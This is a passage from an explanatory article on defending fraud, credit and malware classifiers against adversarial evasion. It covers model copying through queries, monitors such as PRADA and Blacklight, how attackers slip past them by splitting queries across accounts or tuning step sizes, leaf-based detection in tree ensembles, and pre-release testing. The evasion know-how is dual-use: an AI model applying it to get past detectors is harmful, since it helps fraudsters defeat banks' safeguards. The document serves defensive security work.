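Keeping the training data secret gives less protection once the attacker can query the target. *Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses for Adversarial Attacks in ML-based Malware Detection* (Rashid and Such, 2023) compared attackers who had the target's training data with attackers who had only its answers to their queries. Those with the data didn't always do better, perhaps because a surrogate trained on the answers reflects the target's own behaviour.

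It is unclear how much hiding the type of model helps. In *PRADA*, Juuti, Szyller and colleagues (2018) paired image networks of one to five layers as surrogate and target, and transfer fell in 19 of the 20 pairs where the two designs differed. But Amazon's logistic regression usually misclassified adversarial inputs crafted on neural surrogates, even though the researchers who built the surrogates didn't know what kind of model it was.

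Returning labels without scores also helps. In every setup that Juuti and colleagues tested, adversarial examples transferred better when the surrogate had learned from the target's probabilities than from labels alone. Adding noise to the scores is a poor substitute for withholding them. *D-ADD* (2025) explains that noise gives almost no protection against copying from labels, because it has to leave the most likely class unchanged. If a bank reports a fraud score of 0.83 as 0.71, the attacker still learns that the model classed the payment as fraud.

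This secrecy means that honest users learn less about decisions that affect them. A rejected applicant may want to know which features counted most against her, which is also what an attacker wants to know. A lender could explain decisions only to applicants whose identity it has checked, so that collecting hundreds of explanations would take an attacker a long time.

Rate limits slow the collection of labels too. At ten payments a day, one account would take 80 days to make the 800 queries in Papernot and colleagues' main experiments, but 20 accounts could make them in four. The protection therefore depends on how hard it is to get more accounts. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023) reports that one defence against copying forced attackers to create up to 65 accounts to steal a single model. Opening that many accounts is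 much harder at a bank than on a social-media site, but a fraudster can avoid opening any by taking over customers' accounts.

Delay has a similar effect. If a bank holds every unusual payment for an hour, a binary search that takes seven payments will last seven hours, but honest customers who make unusual payments will also wait. Hiding the model's decision works less well, because a fraudster eventually sees whether the money arrived. A spammer whose messages are blocked without notice can open a mailbox behind the same filter and check what gets through.

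### Detecting a copy in progress

Juuti and colleagues built PRADA to detect clients who are copying the model. It measures the distance from each new input to the closest of the client's earlier inputs with the same label. Juuti and colleagues expected an honest client's distances to be roughly normally distributed. But Papernot and colleagues' method creates new inputs by adding a step of fixed size to old ones, so the same few distances keep recurring.

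Once a client has sent 100 inputs, PRADA calculates the Shapiro–Wilk statistic W, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher the better the distances fit a bell curve. It raises an alarm if W is below a threshold the operator chooses. The table shows results for a network that classifies handwritten digits, with a threshold of 0.96.

| Copying method | Queries the attack needs | Queries before detection | Extra queries to avoid detection |
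|---|---|---|---|
| Papernot and colleagues' method | 1,600 | 120 | 14,274 |
| Steps in random directions | 1,600 | 130 | 4,764 |
| Random inputs, then a search for the boundary | 10,000 | 5,560 | 79,980 |

The first two attacks began with 100 genuine images, so PRADA caught them within 20 or 30 artificial ones. To avoid detection, the attacker can send extra inputs that restore the bell curve of distances between inputs. The figures in the last column are lower bounds because the researchers only simulated these distances. They did not find actual inputs that would produce them, and several simple ways of making such inputs failed.

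An attacker can evade PRADA more easily by spreading queries over several accounts, because PRADA examines each client separately and only after 100 inputs. If 800 queries are split evenly over nine accounts, each account sends at most 89, which is too few for PRADA to test.

PRADA raised no false alarms on simulated honest clients of the digit model, but it raised many on the traffic-sign model at the threshold needed to catch one of the attacks. These false alarms came from honest runs of similar pictures, which a car sends as it approaches a sign. Payments could cause the same problem, since a customer who pays the same rent every month also produces the same distance again and again. Juuti and colleagues tested PRADA only on image networks, so its false-alarm rate on payments is unknown.

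### Spotting a search for the boundary

An attacker who searches for a working input by querying the target directly sends long runs of similar inputs. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) proposed keeping a history of queries and looking for such runs. In a typical version, the system converts each query into a short code, compares it with the stored codes, and rejects the query or bans the account if the match is too close. Blacklight, a well-known system of this kind, cut the success rate of some strong attacks to zero.

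Chen and colleagues also introduced attacks designed to avoid this sort of detection, and later ones are very effective. The attacker adjusts the size and direction of his steps until consecutive queries differ just enough to pass. *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (2023) tested six such attacks on four monitoring systems, including Blacklight. Against each system, at least one attack succeeded 99% of the time.

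An operator can respond by flagging queries that are less alike, but this catches more honest users. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) notes that honest queries can also be unexpectedly similar. A surveillance camera, for example, sends nearly identical frames. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) tries to distinguish attacks from similar honest queries by the order of the model's scores. An attacker chooses each query after seeing the last answer, so the scores depend on one another over time, whereas the scores for the camera's frames should not. The operator can make this check even if users see only labels.

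With this second check, Lee and colleagues detected all the attacks on image classifiers, with a false-alarm rate of 6%. Another leading monitor detected 97% of the attacks, with a false-alarm rate of 42%. Even 6% is high, because a bank that applied such a monitor to a million customers' payment histories would wrongly flag 60,000 of them.

Malware detectors need a different monitor, because attackers add whole features to a program instead of shifting many numbers slightly. Rashid and Such (2023), in *MalProtect*, found that earlier monitors were much less effective against these attacks. Their system combines several warning signs, and they report that it cut the evasion rate of query attacks by over 80%.

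Rate limits and query monitors don't stop an attacker who prepares the input without querying the target. As Itzhakev and colleagues point out, a transfer attack needs to query the target only once, with the finished input. These defenses treat that input as an ordinary payment, so the operator can catch the attack only by noticing something wrong with the payment itself.

### Checking the finished input

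The simplest check is whether the input could exist. Raj and colleagues attacked a random forest by moving the features of each network connection by a hundredth of a standard deviation. They had stored the protocol as a whole number, so this step could turn a protocol code of 1 into something like 1.004. No real connection has a fractional protocol code, and one rule would reject every row that contains one. A detector that computes its own features from real packets would never receive such a row.

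Checking that each record obeys the table's rules causes few false alarms, because legitimate inputs obey them, but it stops only attacks that ignore the rules. CAA, the attack that got most of the risky loan applications past XGBoost, keeps every record within the rules.

Anomaly detection can flag inputs that are possible but unusual. Itzhakev and colleagues compare an input with genuine records of the predicted class, which helps because an altered loan application may look ordinary among all applications but odd among those the lender approved. The researchers also use the SHAP values described earlier to check whether the model relied on unusual features for a record of that class.

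An operator of a tree ensemble can look more specifically at which leaves the input reaches. Devos, Perini and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Evasion Attacks in Deployed Tree Ensembles*, start from the observation that an ensemble has far more possible combinations of leaves than the training data can cover. On housing data with eight features, an ensemble of eight small trees had 385,214 possible combinations, while the whole dataset had 20,600 records.

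A record that the ensemble classifies correctly usually reaches leaves that mostly favour the right class. An attack replaces just enough of them to change the answer, and Devos and colleagues reasoned that this tends to produce a combination unlike any in the training data. Their score for an input x is

score(x) = min over stored records r of (number of trees in which x and r reach different leaves)

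where the stored records are training examples that the ensemble classified correctly and that have the same label as the one it gives x. An input with a high score resembles none of them, so the system can decline to classify it and send it for review.

For instance, suppose a bank's model has five trees, and the bank has stored two legitimate payments, which reached leaves (2, 1, 4, 2, 1) and (2, 3, 4, 3, 2). The model classifies two new payments as legitimate, one of which a fraudster has altered. The unaltered payment reaches (2, 1, 4, 3, 1). It differs from the first stored payment in one tree and from the second in two, so its score is the smaller number, 1. The altered payment reaches (2, 4, 1, 3, 3). It differs from the first stored payment in four trees and from the second in three, so its score is 3. If the bank reviews every payment that scores above 2, it would stop the altered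 payment and let the other through.

### How well does the leaf score work?

Devos and colleagues tested the score on eight datasets with XGBoost, random forests and robustly trained forests, using four attacks. The leaf-by-leaf search described earlier and the exact method from *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph, 2015) both look for the smallest change that makes the ensemble misclassify an input. The altered inputs barely cross the decision boundary, so the ensemble usually gives its wrong answer with low confidence. The other two attacks, Veritas and Cube, tend to produce wrong answers with high confidence.

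The table shows how well four detectors separated altered records from normal ones. Each figure is the chance that a randomly chosen altered record gets a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. "Unsure" and "confident" describe the ensemble's wrong answers.

| Detector | XGBoost, unsure | XGBoost, confident | Random forest, unsure | Random forest, confident |
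|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaf score | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Closeness to the decision boundary | 0.98 | 0.63 | 0.99 | 0.76 |
| Isolation forest | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.63 |
| Local outlier factor | 0.52 | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.78 |

Flagging inputs near the decision boundary works very well against weaker attacks, but an attacker can easily defeat it by pushing the input further past the boundary. The leaf score works well against both the weaker attacks and these stronger ones. The two general anomaly detectors did poorly because most of the altered records still looked ordinary in feature space.

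An earlier version of the work, *Adversarial Example Detection in Deployed Tree Ensembles* (Devos, Meert and Davis, 2022), also applied random changes that affected as many features as the adversarial changes and had the same maximum size. The random changes usually altered which leaf an example reached in far fewer trees. The difference was smaller on data with few features, where a random change is more likely to affect a feature that many trees use.

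Computing the leaf score took less than 0.2 milliseconds per record on six of the eight datasets. On the largest one, storing only a tenth of the records cut the time by 97% with almost no loss of detection. The operator doesn't have to retrain the ensemble, so its accuracy stays the same on the inputs it still classifies. By contrast, the robustly trained forest was right only 69% of the time on the forest-survey data in the 2022 version, compared with 76% for an ordinary forest and 89% for XGBoost. The two defences can work together, since the leaf score detected attacks on the robust forests almost as well.

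The false alarms are harder to judge because half the test records were altered, while at a bank the share might be one in ten thousand. Suppose a million payments include 100 altered ones, and the bank picks a threshold that catches 90% of these and flags 5% of the normal payments. Its analysts would receive 90 altered payments among about 50,000 normal ones. At five minutes per payment, reviewing them all would take more than 4,000 hours. A higher threshold would cut the false alarms but miss more attacks. Devos and colleagues warn that the threshold may be hard to set in practice.

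Honest behaviour can also be new to the bank. A customer's first payment abroad may reach a combination of leaves that the bank has never stored, so false alarms could most affect customers whose circumstances have just changed.

None of the four attacks used a surrogate or tried to keep the score low. An input built with a surrogate also has to change enough leaves to reverse the ensemble's answer, so the score may well detect many such inputs. But a fraudster who designs a payment to resemble the customer's usual ones could reach a familiar combination of leaves and get a score of zero. An attacker with a copy of the trees could search for a payment that both passes the model and stays close to genuine ones, and a good test of the detector would include this attack.

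### A second opinion

A bank can add a second model that uses different data, such as the device a payment comes from. If 40% of altered payments pass the first model, 30% pass the second, and the two make their mistakes independently, only 12% pass both. If every payment that fools the second model also fools the first, 30% pass both. The second model should therefore depend on things the attacker didn't change.

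Rashid and Such tested a strict version of this idea, in which a program counts as malware if any one of several models flags it. No surrogate-built example got past this combination on their Windows data, but the rule also flagged many harmless programs. False alarms are a problem for human review too. It lets a bank question a payment without refusing it outright, but customers still have to wait, and analysts who receive hundreds of false alarms for every real attack may start to approve payments without looking closely.

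### Do changing or randomised models help?

Some operators might try to make the target itself unpredictable. Rashid and Such tested four defences that do this. One replaces its networks after a set number of queries, and another chooses among different kinds of model each time. In principle, this disrupts an attacker who is collecting answers, because the answers no longer all come from a single model.

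The attacker in these tests trained a decision tree, a neural network, a random forest and a support vector machine as surrogates on the target's labels. He then altered malware in feature space and kept only the examples that fooled at least three surrogates. The highest evasion rate for these examples against a defence was 96% on each of two Android datasets and 42% on the Windows dataset, where he could only add features. These rates exclude the discarded examples, so the share of all malware that evaded the defences was probably lower.

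Rashid and Such also varied how many labels the attacker collected. On the Android apps, about 40% of the examples evaded the defences when the surrogates were trained on only a couple of programs. Surrogates can't have learned much from so little data, so many of these successes may be due to fragile targets rather than good surrogates. With more than 100 training programs from one of the Android sets, the evasion rate was over 80% against nearly all the changing defences. A limit of 100 queries would therefore have made little difference.

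Three of the four defences varied too little to matter. An example that evaded one of these once evaded it on all 100 attempts. The fourth, StratDef, mixes different kinds of model to limit transfer between them. Fewer than 1% of the examples evaded it on the newer Android apps, but on the older ones, an example that evaded it once did so 95% of the time on average.

Changing the model does even less against an attacker who makes no queries, since he has no answers to become outdated. It hinders him only if the models differ so much that one example can't fool most of them. Choosing among them at random may even help him. Suppose an altered payment fools three of a bank's five models, and the bank picks one at random for each attempt. The payment passes 60% of the time, and if the fraudster can try it three times, it has a 1 − 0.4³, or about 94%, chance of passing at least once. The bank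 can prevent the retries by blocking the account after the first failure. Random choice also affects honest customers, because two identical loan applications could get different answers on the same day.

### Testing before release

An operator can estimate how well these measures work by attacking its own system first. Unlike an outsider, it can query the model freely and compare transferred examples with a direct attack.

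The test should use several surrogates because Djilani and colleagues' results varied widely from one network to another. The operator could try several neural designs, a tabular foundation model and a tree ensemble, and report both the median and the worst result. Rashid and Such's attacker did better with four kinds of surrogate than with one neural network, which suggests also testing an attack that combines surrogates.

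The surrogates should also be trained on data an attacker might have. Training them on the target's own training set produces a useful worst case, but a second test should use older records, records from another source, or a table missing some of the bank's private features. The altered inputs should be real objects wherever possible. A bank can create test payments, run them through the software that computes its features, and count only the ones that would still move the money.

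Whether an attack succeeds also depends on the decision threshold. If an attack lowers a fraudulent payment's score from 0.95 to 0.60, it counts as a failed attack in an experiment with a cut-off of 0.5, but the payment goes through at a bank that blocks only scores above 0.9. The test should use the bank's real cut-off, start from payments that the system would have blocked, and include random changes of the same size for comparison.

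To attack the model directly, the operator can use Kantchelian and colleagues' exact method, with added limits on what can change in the input. If it finds no adversarial example within those limits, an attack using a surrogate won't find one either. When the exact search is too slow, the operator can use a faster tool such as Veritas. Devos and colleagues used it in the 2022 experiments to produce about 180,000 adversarial examples in just under 46 hours, or roughly one a second. *Faster Repeated Evasion Attacks in Tree Ensembles* (2024) describes a way to speed up repeated attacks by searching only the features most likely to matter, on average 19% of them. The restricted search missed an average of 6.4% of the adversarial examples, so an operator could use it to look for weaknesses but not to prove that there are none.

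Finally, the operator should run test attacks against the complete system, including its validity checks, anomaly detector and human review. Some of the test attackers should know about these defences, because the query monitors described above did well until researchers designed attacks to avoid them.

### What the rules require

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be resilient against attempts to exploit their weaknesses. Where appropriate, their developers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to several kinds of attack, explicitly including adversarial examples. The article doesn't set a minimum robust accuracy or prescribe a particular test. The EU has delayed these duties until December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act and until August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

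The list of high-risk systems includes models that assess people's creditworthiness but excludes those that detect financial fraud. A bank's loan model can therefore fall under Article 15 while its fraud model, which faces more determined attackers, does not. Article 86 also gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions based on listed systems, which limits how much a lender can keep secret from applicants.

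Some of the simplest classical models may not count as AI under the Act. The European Commission's February 2025 guidelines on the definition of an AI system exclude certain systems based on linear or logistic regression because they do not go beyond basic data processing. The guidelines aren't binding, and a lender would take a risk by assuming that the exclusion covers a regression model that refuses loans. The definition is meant to include ordinary machine learning, such as tree ensembles trained on labelled data.

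The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) offers voluntary guidance. Its 2025 report NIST AI 100-2 sets out common terms for attacks on machine learning and the defences against them, and covers evasion through transfer. The same year, NIST proposed control overlays for AI, which adapt its general catalogue of security controls to particular uses. One proposed overlay is for predictive AI, which includes fraud and credit models.
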